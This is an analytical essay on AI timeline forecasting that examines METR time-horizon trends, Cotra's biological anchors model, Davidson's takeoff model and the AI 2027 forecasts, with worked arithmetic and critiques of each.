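Two weeks after the original forecast, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the trend with more tasks and gave a different doubling time for each starting year. The last column applies each doubling time to Cotra's five hours.

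| Models fitted | Doubling time | Five hours after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 18 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 35 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 86 hours |

So the same measurements support a forecast of 18 hours or 86, depending only on where the trend line starts. (METR rounds 196 days to seven months, though it is closer to six and a half.) The longest fit uses the most history, but it gives weight to GPT-2, a 2019 model that today's systems barely resemble. The shortest fit describes the recent past better but rests on the fewest models, and METR gave no confidence interval for it. For the middle row, METR gave an interval of 107 to 161 days, which alone produces forecasts from 24 to 53 hours.

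Changing the tasks also made progress since 2023 look about 20% faster, partly because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, using even longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. At that pace, the calculation above gives 50 hours, which is above Cotra's 80th percentile.

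The line is usually started in 2024 because companies began releasing reasoning models then, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for an acceleration in four measures and found one in three of them, at around that time. It cautioned that the speed-up may not extend to work whose correctness is hard to check. The arrival of reasoning models is a good reason to prefer the later start, but it is a causal argument, and someone who thinks the gains from these models will run out can use the same fact to argue for the slower line. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* included such a slowdown as one of its three trends, with the seven-month pace returning by the end of 2026. By METR's November figure, it hadn't returned yet.

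A better statistical fit won't settle the matter. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted growth curves of four shapes to the January data. The curves matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. A forecaster can calculate the answer for two or three starting years, publish all the results, and say which one the median relies on. Cotra came close to doing this. She named the ambiguity and adjusted her median for it, but not by enough.

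### How far to trust a horizon

Cotra's starting value was itself uncertain. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. If the horizon doubles every four months, after a year the ends of that interval become about 23 and 97 hours.

The interval for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was even wider, running from 5.3 hours to 66, as Cotra reports. The upper end is more than 12 times the lower, and at 3.6 months per doubling, horizons would take about 13 months to grow that much. The lower end is no higher than the central estimate for the previous model. The interval is so wide because the test has too few tasks that the model still fails, a problem called saturation. Of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. A handful of results therefore determines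 the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. By March 2026, METR (2026) was warning that its estimates were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. It gave the example of a modelling mistake whose correction had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% while barely changing those of older models.

Those long tasks also have the least reliable human times. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set, METR had measured human times for five, and the rest were estimates. Measuring them is expensive because it means paying several engineers to spend days on the same problem, and some of them will fail. As a result, most of the human times are estimates in the range that current models have reached.

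*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a forum user and dated 29 November 2026, tests how much METR's results depend on its figures for how long people take to complete the tasks. METR treats each of these times as exact. The re-analysis allowed for failed attempts, small samples and guesswork, and carried that uncertainty through to the results. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and an error in the timings as large as the typical difference between two engineers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

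On a logarithmic scale, correcting horizons that are all too low by a factor of 2.3 moves the whole line up by the same distance without changing its slope. A forecast of when AI reaches some horizon would be off by about four months at the current pace, or eight months at the old one. The slope changes only if the error grows with the length of the task. That could happen if METR's strongest engineers tended to get the hardest tasks, because their quick times would make the newest models look less capable than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this because METR hasn't released the necessary data.

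Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned a different assumption in October 2026. METR's curve treats every doubling of the time a task takes a person as the same increase in difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship from the data instead and found that this assumption roughly holds over most of the range, but that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although the two look identical on METR's chart. Their curve also predicted results better than METR's on tasks held back from the fitting.

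This casts little doubt on the overall trend. Direct estimates of each model's ability, without conversion into human time, fell almost exactly on METR's original points. It is a stronger reason to doubt confident forecasts, because nobody knows whether 100-hour tasks will continue the straight part of the relationship or form another flat stretch. If they form a flat stretch, horizons could jump from days to months while the models improve only slightly.

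Cotra suspects something similar for a different reason. One person has to do a one-hour debugging job from start to finish, but a team can split a month-long project into pieces. She compares such projects to a school test of a hundred questions, which is a hundred short tasks. If long projects are mostly like that, an AI that reliably handled 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, and a horizon of a year would mean little. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because the people on a big project still need to understand the whole project.

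### Training for the test, and tasks without a mark scheme

Unlike transistor counts, AI benchmark scores can rise because companies train their models for the tests that forecasters watch. METR's defenders had pointed to other benchmarks with similar trends. A critic of the METR chart, replying to readers of Transformer, says that those benchmarks also rely on guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and that the leading companies tune their models aggressively for all of them. If so, the agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same practices could be inflating all the trends. METR does remove tasks that models can pass without doing the work, and its January revision dropped 15 tasks for that and other faults. Removing them helps with cheating, but it doesn't correct for a company that really does make its models better at self-contained programming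 problems and at little else.

The bigger gap is between work that a program can mark and work that needs judgment. Tasks that METR can mark automatically also suit companies' training methods, because reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) works best where success is easy to check. In its November update, METR added tasks without a clear right answer. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its researchers found none of the results clearly useful. It also asked models to grade philosophical arguments, which they did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

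Earlier attempts to apply the measure to other fields also had trouble. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found little connection between how long video-understanding tasks take humans and how often AI succeeds at them, and that other researchers found the connection weak across a broad range of economically relevant work. Where the connection is weak, a time horizon hardly means anything, so a forecast about software can't simply be applied to office work. Models may be improving just as quickly at those jobs, but forecasters need a separate measure to find out.

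### An index built from many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems by not using human time. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together, choosing the values that best fit the models' actual scores. A model can get an index score without taking every test, and when models max out one benchmark, the index relies on harder ones.

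The drawback, according to Nguyen and Fithian, is that the index is less interpretable. A ten-point increase has no meaning outside the index, and, as with IQ, ten points at the top may not represent the same improvement as ten points lower down. Someone who extrapolates the index a year ahead has to interpret the resulting score by looking at what models with similar scores could do, which is impossible if the score is far above that of any existing model.

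The index is useful for checking whether progress has sped up, because it doesn't depend on one set of software tasks. It rose faster from 2024, as METR's horizons did. But it consists of benchmarks, mostly ones with checkable answers, so the critic's point about shared errors applies to it too.

### Spotting a bend in OpenAI's training record

An analyst can look for a bend by comparing how well the data fit one straight line and two lines that meet at a breakpoint. Two lines always fit at least as well as one because they are more flexible. To be evidence of a bend, the improvement has to be larger than chance would produce, and it is far more convincing if it also appears in other data.

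One example is OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss, which its chief scientist published on 22 November 2026. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of text. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that better prediction is the source of most of what modern AI can do, and that the techniques added afterwards mainly harness it.

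*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR by Cotra and Denain (2026), fits two joined lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. All were tested on text from OpenAI's own code that they hadn't been trained on. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. A forecaster who extended the old line in January 2026 would have expected as much improvement over a whole year as OpenAI then made about every seven weeks.

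OpenAI acknowledges that the test text is small. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also reports a worry that the figures don't correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI's models divide text into pieces. The change could distort the early slope, and therefore the factor of seven, but it happened too early to cause a drop in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord was concerned that the whole shape might be an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, which seems reasonable given how steep the drop is.

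Even if the bend is real, the 13 points fit two explanations that lead to different forecasts. Loss had hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when, Mowshowitz notes, OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning models. A forum user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the company was catching up: it had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and applied two years of saved-up research all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model of that period in similar terms. If gw is right, the line should flatten again once the backlog is gone. If AI systems are instead now doing much of the research, the steep slope could last or get steeper.

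A bend in the loss curve also doesn't have to appear in what models can do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in December. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but loss leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds.

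According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers noted on 5 December that two broader measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, hadn't shown the same break in trend. They hypothesized that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which a test of single predictions can't detect. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reports some contrary evidence. METR's assessment of Anthropic found progress about twice as fast as a year earlier on the company's internal version of the Epoch index.

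Extending the indexes is the safer way to forecast what AI will be able to do in 2027, because they come closer to measuring capability. Multiplying their slopes by seven would be a mistake. But the loss record is a good reason to give fast outcomes more probability than the indexes alone would support, and OpenAI's next few models should help show whether the company was only catching up.

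## Causal models that turn computing power into a date

The best-known causal models of AI treat computing power as the main driver of progress, whereas trend lines like METR's leave it out. The causal models estimate how much computing power a developer would need to train an AI of a given ability, and then when a developer could afford that much.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, about 10^23 for GPT-3 in 2020. Researchers also keep finding methods that reach the same ability with fewer operations, which forecasters call algorithmic progress. They multiply training compute by this efficiency gain to get effective compute. If a new method reaches the same ability with half the operations, effective compute doubles even when training compute stays the same.

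### The arithmetic

With an estimate of how far effective compute has to grow and how fast it is growing, the waiting time is

years = log(total growth needed) / log(growth per year)

If training compute grows fourfold each year and better algorithms double what each operation achieves, effective compute grows eightfold a year. If algorithms improve sixfold instead, effective compute grows 24-fold.

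| Total growth needed | At 8 times a year | At 24 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 4.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 10^10 | 11.1 years | 7.2 years |

A bad guess about how much compute AGI needs changes the forecast date surprisingly little. An error of a factor of a million shifts the date by 6.6 years at the slower growth rate and by a little over four at the faster one. An error in the growth rate matters more when compute has further to grow. Tripling the rate brings the date forward by a year and a half in the first row and by almost four years in the second.

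### Using the brain as a yardstick

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) applied this reasoning to transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra pictured AI that would make the economy grow about ten times as fast. People often quote her date for AGI as well, though AGI isn't quite the same milestone.

Nobody knows how much compute TAI needs, but the human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra started by estimating the brain's computing power. Drawing on work by her colleague Joe Carlsmith, she took 10^15 operations a second as her central estimate. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each fires between once every ten seconds and twice a second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times the brain's computing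 power, or 10^16 operations a second, in case engineers' designs turn out less efficient than evolution's.

That is only the computing power needed to run the model. For training it, Cotra had six competing estimates, the "anchors" of the title.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A person takes about 32 years, or 10^9 seconds, to grow from a baby into an adult at peak productivity. In that time the brain performs

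10^15 operations a second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 operations

This is only about ten times what DeepMind had used by 2019 to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra then multiplied the figure by about 1,000 for three reasons. AI systems need far more examples than people do, and GPT-3 had already been trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text. Babies get a head start from evolution. Manufactured things also tend to cost at least a thousand times more to make than their natural counterparts. She admitted the exact multiplier was somewhat arbitrary.

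At the other extreme, the evolution anchor is the total number of operations performed by all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons appeared, about 10^16 seconds ago. Most of these animals were tiny, so Cotra took a nematode worm as typical. If 10^21 such animals are alive at any moment and each performs 10^4 operations a second, together they perform 10^25 a second, or 10^41 over the whole period.

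Three anchors in between come from how neural networks learn, and they drive most of the result:

training compute = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

Cotra expected a model of the required size to have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. From existing networks, she estimated that a model with P parameters needs roughly 1,700 × P^0.8 training examples, or 6.5 × 10^14 in this case. If each example lasts a year, or 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, training takes about 2 × 10^38 operations. Her full version, which used a range for every input, had a median of 10^38.

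Cotra was most uncertain about the length of an example, which she defined as how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. When a model is predicting text, that takes about a second. But TAI might have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and natural selection took whole generations to favor the animals that learned better. Developers can shorten examples by having a model imitate experts, rewarding promising intermediate steps, or breaking a long chain of reasoning into short ones. Cotra therefore used short, medium and long versions, with examples of about half a minute, nine hours and a year.

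The genome anchor also uses training examples that last years, but assumes a model with only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one for each byte of information in human DNA. Cotra was sceptical of it. By her estimate, training an ordinary network to pick up unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person would have cost about $200 million in 2020, which would explain why nobody had done it. If a genome's worth of parameters were enough, the same training would have cost a few million dollars, and researchers who tried should have succeeded.

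| Anchor | Median compute with 2020 algorithms | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short examples | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium examples | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long examples | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | no estimate | 10% |

The lifetime anchor ends up at 10^28 operations rather than 10^27 because Cotra ruled out amounts of compute that companies had already used and gave less weight to amounts they could easily have afforded. If 10^24 operations were enough, somebody would probably have built TAI already and made a large profit.

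Cotra set the weights by judgment. She gave an 80% chance that the long-example network, or something needing less computing power, would work. She could see how someone might put the chance at one in three, but not much lower.

### When somebody can pay for it

Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to rise rapidly to $1 billion in 2025, then grow more slowly, at first doubling every two years. She expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the compute required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. According to Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the model, she capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's GDP and expected computing prices to level off after falling a millionfold.

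If algorithmic efficiency doubles every two and a half years, each decade brings four doublings from cheaper computing, five from spending and four from algorithms. These thirteen doublings multiply effective compute by about 8,000 over the decade, or by about 2.5 each year.

According to a figure Cotra later gave for 2025 prices, $1 billion buys almost 4 × 10^27 operations. The medium neural network anchor needs about eight million times as many. That is 23 doublings, or about 18 years, so a company could afford that much computation around 2043. This shortcut ignores algorithmic progress before 2025 and the slowdown Cotra expected after about 2040, when spending would near its cap.

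Her full model runs this calculation over the full range of anchors. It gave about an 8% chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability reached 50% in 2052, and Cotra rounded this median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. If TAI needs more compute than even the evolution anchor implies, the model counts it as not arriving this century.

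### What moves the date

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and superforecasters, people with top records at predicting mostly geopolitical events. Some questions were close to the inputs of Cotra's model. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* puts the superforecasters' answers into that model and leaves the anchors unchanged. This moves the model's median date from 2050 to about 2090.

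The biggest difference came from spending on the largest training run, which the superforecasters expected to double every 8.4 years, while Cotra's average over the century was 2.5 years. They also expected computing prices to halve every 4.1 years. They were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, expecting the computing power needed to halve every 1.6 years, but the tournament had asked them only about image recognition.

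The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but a company had already spent more by 2023. Cotra's figure of $1 billion for 2025 was still far above any known run at that point. The superforecasters supplied inputs for the model without accepting its structure. With their inputs, it gives a 35% chance of TAI by 2070, but when the organisers asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%.

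The choice of anchor can move the date about as much. If effective compute grows 2.5 times a year, going from the short neural network anchor to the long one, a factor of ten million, adds about 18 years, compared with about five if it grows 24 times a year. How to compare a computer with a brain therefore matters much less when effective compute is growing fast, so a forecaster with limited time should check the growth rate first.

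### Moravec's precedent and the reply

In 2021 Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach, citing the roboticist Hans Moravec as a cautionary example. In 1988 Moravec used what was known about the retina to estimate that a brain performs 10^13 operations a second. He predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed around 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive with them. Supercomputers reached it two years early, but human-level AI did not arrive.

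Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind needs at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph only the first. Cotra had added the computing power needed for training, which Moravec left out, but Yudkowsky thought she still didn't know the other two. A brain runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, yet nobody would forecast AGI for the year computers could draw 20 watts. Since machines and brains use energy so differently, he saw no reason to expect them to use computing operations in similar ways. He also expected researchers to find a quite different method well before 2050.

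Holden Karnofsky, who worked with Cotra at Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific complaints he had heard about the model but still thought it useful. His *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* argues that the model gives a rough latest date for TAI. Training an enormous network by trial and error is a crude, expensive way to build TAI, and by the time a company can afford it, someone will probably have succeeded that way or found a cheaper one. A new method would bring TAI forward, but the rough latest date would still stand. Karnofsky didn't mind the comparison with Moravec either. He thought that if TAI does arrive within a few decades of 2010, Moravec's 1988 forecast was impressive.

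This is a soft bound, because money for chips may not be enough. Karnofsky acknowledged in *Forecasting transformative AI* that developers also need researchers and experiments, and that it might be prohibitively hard to give an AI the vast number of attempts it needs at a task like scientific research.

I think this reply rescues the calculation but changes the meaning of 2050.

 

Cotra offered 2050 as a median, and most people quoted it that way. A median should turn out too late only half the time, whereas an upper bound should usually be too late.

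### How the forecast has held up

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median ten years earlier, to 2040. The reasons Hadshar lists include three corrections to the price of computing: newer chips were two to three times as powerful as the ones Cotra had used for reference, large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price, and developers were getting more out of each chip. Together these corrections lower the price by a factor of 6 to 14. Growth of 2.5 times a year would make up that factor in only two or three years, so most of the ten-year shift must have come from other changes.

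By 2026, even 2040 looked late to many forecasters. Sarma and colleagues report that compute-based models now tend to centre on the 2030s. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes the error mainly to underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. It draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared Epoch AI's data and projections with the assumptions in Cotra's model and in Davidson's 2023 successor, which lets AI speed up research. Both forecasters expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's figure was 200%, or a tripling every year. Their assumptions about spending and the price of computing were close, but they did not account for companies training models for longer.

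Effective compute had therefore grown about 10.7 times a year, not the 3.6 they had assumed. (The 3.6 is higher than the 2.5 above partly because Cotra expected faster growth before 2025 than after.) Growth from GPT-3's 10^23 operations to the medium neural network anchor takes about 21 years at 3.6 times a year and 11 years at 10.7, so the date moves from 2041 to 2031. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, he got 2030.

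The anchors did less harm to the forecast than their critics had feared. According to Astral Codex Ten, the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only a brain-sized network with training examples that each last hours to days barely changes the result. That may have been luck. Nobody has built TAI yet, so nobody can say which anchor was right or whether a recalculated date of 2030 is correct.

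Yudkowsky was right that ignorance about algorithms could make Cotra's date wrong, and right to expect transformative AI sooner than she did. But the new method he expected hasn't appeared. Most of the progress missing from her forecast came from improvements to the kind of neural network she had modelled.

Two other critics came closer to the actual fault. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the elaborate model depended on a few rough guesses, and mentioned in passing that its forecast for algorithms relied on one paper about image recognition. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that Cotra had used single values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in prices when she should have used ranges. This made the model overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

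### How fast algorithms improve

Cotra had acknowledged this weakness, writing that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained a series of image classifiers until each matched AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The best classifier of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for TAI, because researchers can't directly optimise for something nobody has built and may have to solve several separate problems at once.

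That adjustment was reasonable but went in the wrong direction. Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task, with most of the possible savings already made, while the frontier had much more room for improvement. Later research found that measured rates of algorithmic progress differ tenfold depending on how hard the task is.

Newer estimates are higher still. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year. Over five years, a gain of 30% a year makes each operation nearly four times as productive, while tripling every year makes it 243 times as productive and a sixfold gain every year makes it almost 8,000 times as productive.

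Kaplan's December 2026 post on Anthropic's models supports the same conclusion. He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Astral Codex Ten had credited the improvement since 2020 to compute and giant data centres, but Kaplan is better placed to know, at least about Anthropic. He also said that outsiders usually overestimated Anthropic's training compute. Anyone who overestimates the compute behind a model will credit too much of its ability to chips and too little to algorithms, so a tripling each year may be too low.

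Chips still matter. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas. But Cotra's model multiplies hardware and algorithms as if they were independent. If chip supplies stopped growing, algorithmic progress would probably slow too, and the date would be delayed by more than her model implies.

### Leaving out the brain, and adding an economy

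Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, estimates the compute requirement without relying on biological comparisons. It uses scaling laws, which describe how a language model's loss falls as developers add parameters and data. Some loss always remains because human writing is partly unpredictable. The rest measures how far the model's text differs from a person's. The smaller that difference, the more text a perfect judge would need to read to tell the two apart.

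A forecaster using this method picks a length of text, such as that of a scientific paper, and estimates how much compute a model would need to write text of that length that is indistinguishable from a human's. A model that good could do the work of writing such papers. The estimate is meant as an upper limit, since an AI could be useful to science long before it could fool a perfect judge. The forecaster still has to assume that the scaling laws hold far beyond existing models and decide which length of text matters. The second problem is much like Cotra's problem with the length of an example. As before, the forecaster then projects growth in spending, hardware and algorithms to find the date when the requirement will be met.

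GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, models the growth in spending on compute, which Cotra had to assume. In GATE, effective compute determines what share of the economy's tasks AI can do, automation raises output, and investors decide how much of that output to put into more computing. If AI earns more, they buy more chips, and the next round of automation comes sooner. A user can test what would happen if investors became more cautious or if adapting the economy to AI proved expensive. But the user must still enter a figure for the compute that full automation would take, and GATE provides no better way to estimate it than the earlier models did.

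## Causal models of AI speeding up AI research

In Cotra's model, algorithms improve at a steady pace no matter how capable AI becomes. This assumption is reasonable while people do nearly all the research. But if AI makes researchers faster, they find better algorithms sooner, and the AI built with those algorithms speeds up research even more. A forecaster who leaves out this loop will probably predict too late a date, and can't estimate how fast AI would improve once it does the research itself. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that such a loop would lead to an "intelligence explosion", and later forecasters have tried to calculate whether and when this would happen.

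### The research production function

Economists relate research effort to the progress it brings with a research production function. A simple version for AI is

growth rate of A = c × L^α × E^ε / A^β

A is software efficiency, or how much capability developers get from each computing operation. L is research labor, human or AI, and E is the computing power available for experiments. The constant c only sets the units.

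The exponents matter more. α measures how much extra labor helps. If α is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for results. ε measures the same thing for experiments. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.3, the same researchers with the same chips improve software about 19% more slowly after each doubling of A.

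While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose AI does all of it, on a fixed number of chips. Each doubling of A lets those chips run about twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(α − β)

Progress accelerates by itself if α is greater than β. Forecasters often write this condition as r > 1, where r = α/β.

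This example assumes that α is 0.6 and the first doubling takes 12 months. If β is 0.3, r is 2 and each doubling takes 81% as long as the one before, so the second takes 9.7 months and the third 7.9. Five doublings, a 32-fold gain, take 41 months. The formula implies that infinitely many more would fit into the next 23 months, so in reality some limit that it leaves out would have to slow progress. If β is 0.9, r is two thirds and each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before, so the second takes 14.8 months and the third 18.2. Five doublings take 95 months, and progress keeps slowing unless somebody adds chips.

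Progress can still surge when r is below 1. If a company goes from a thousand human researchers to the equivalent of a million, research speeds up a lot at first and only then starts to slow down.

### Whether experiments hold the loop back

With α fixed at 0.6, a million times as much labor would make progress about 4,000 times as fast on the same chips. That is hard to believe if an important experiment uses thousands of chips for days. If researchers can add little when they are short of chips, α falls towards zero as labor grows, and then even a small β stops the acceleration.

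Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) guessed in *Timelines Forecast* that AI which makes researchers 50% more productive might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15%, because of compute bottlenecks. That corresponds to an α of about 0.34 in the formula. Kaplan's remark that compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research also suggests that these bottlenecks could be severe.

On the other hand, better researchers get more out of each experiment. Eli Lifland also expects companies with a lot of AI labor to move towards research that needs fewer chips. And companies keep buying chips, so E doesn't stay fixed. These arguments are reasonable, but they don't give a value for α. No company has ever had a million researchers, so nobody has measured how much a company would gain by going from 100,000 to a million.

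### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) included the loop in a model like Cotra's. Davidson defined "takeoff" as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by their value, and AI that could do all of them.

Davidson replaced Cotra's assumption of steady improvement in algorithms and chips with a production function for each. As in GATE, more valuable AI attracts more spending, which raises effective compute. AI also takes over a growing share of the research tasks.

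Davidson guessed that AI able to do every task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. He expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year between those two points, and possibly a hundredfold. Fivefold annual growth would close the gap in 5.7 years, and hundredfold growth would close it in two.

He estimated that automating 20% of research tasks would speed up research by a factor of about 1.3, and automating 40% by about 1.8. Simple arithmetic gives similar numbers. If AI does 20% of the work and people spend the saved time on the rest, they get 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as much done. At 40%, the figure is 1.67. The gains are modest until AI can do most of the work, and then they rise steeply. In Davidson's simulations, automation made takeoff about 2.5 times shorter.

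The 10,000-fold gap is the model's weak point. A comparison with chimpanzees suggests a much smaller one. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, which Davidson equates with only ten times as much training compute, and chimpanzees probably couldn't do 20% of our tasks. But this comparison puts intelligence on a single scale, and the gap could be larger if machines are so much better at some tasks than others that they do the easiest fifth decades before the rest. Davidson suggested that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive work of 1700, most of it in farming, with methods that could not come close to automating all of it.

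Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, he gave a 25% chance to a takeoff of under a year, 50% to one of under three years and 80% to one of under ten. These odds also depended on how hard AGI is to build. His median requirement was 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms, and lowering it to 10^31 raised the chance of a takeoff of under a year to 40%. He described his probabilities as "very much in flux". His settings put AGI at about 2040, ten years later than Crox's updated settings did. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets anyone change the model's inputs.

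### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic wrote the accompanying forecast of when the leading company would have a "superhuman coder". They defined this as AI that does research coding 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, with the company able to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing power.

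Their simpler method, time-horizon extension, starts from METR's estimate that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. They chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, between METR's long-run and recent figures, and each forecaster judged what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic said a month and a half of work, while Lifland said ten years because he thought METR's tasks were much tidier than real ones.

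They gave 45% to 50% probability to steady doublings and 40% to 45% to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. They gave the remaining 10% to a curve on which each doubling takes longer than the last. The table applies the two main curves to the two requirements, counting 2,000 hours as a year of work.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
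|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The two forecasters then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models internally than they have released. Last, they accounted for AI speeding up AI research by multiplying the pace of algorithmic progress by a factor that rose from about 1.1 in 2025 to 8.5, in Lifland's version, when the superhuman coder arrives. Both got a median arrival date of 2027.

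They preferred their other method, called "benchmarks and gaps". It starts with the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks, and adds the time needed to get from there to real work inside an AI company. The table gives median estimates in months, at the pace of progress in 2024. The right-hand column combines the answers of professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

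| What the AI still has to manage | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Work without ready-made tests | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 2 |
| An AI company's specialised work | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Speed and low cost | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything the forecasters overlooked | 5.5 | 14.7 |

Lifland's gaps add up to about three and a half years and FutureSearch's to more than six, before counting any speedup from AI. The resulting medians were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After allowing for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics, they moved to 2030, 2028 and 2033.

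### A curve that reaches infinity

The best-known criticism came from a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. It concentrates on the superexponential curve. If T₀ is the current doubling time and each doubling takes d times as long as the one before, n doublings take

t = T₀ × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

As n grows, dⁿ approaches zero and the total approaches T₀ / (1 − d). If T₀ is 4.5 months and d is 0.9, that limit is 45 months. Counting from March 2025, the time horizon becomes infinite around December 2028.

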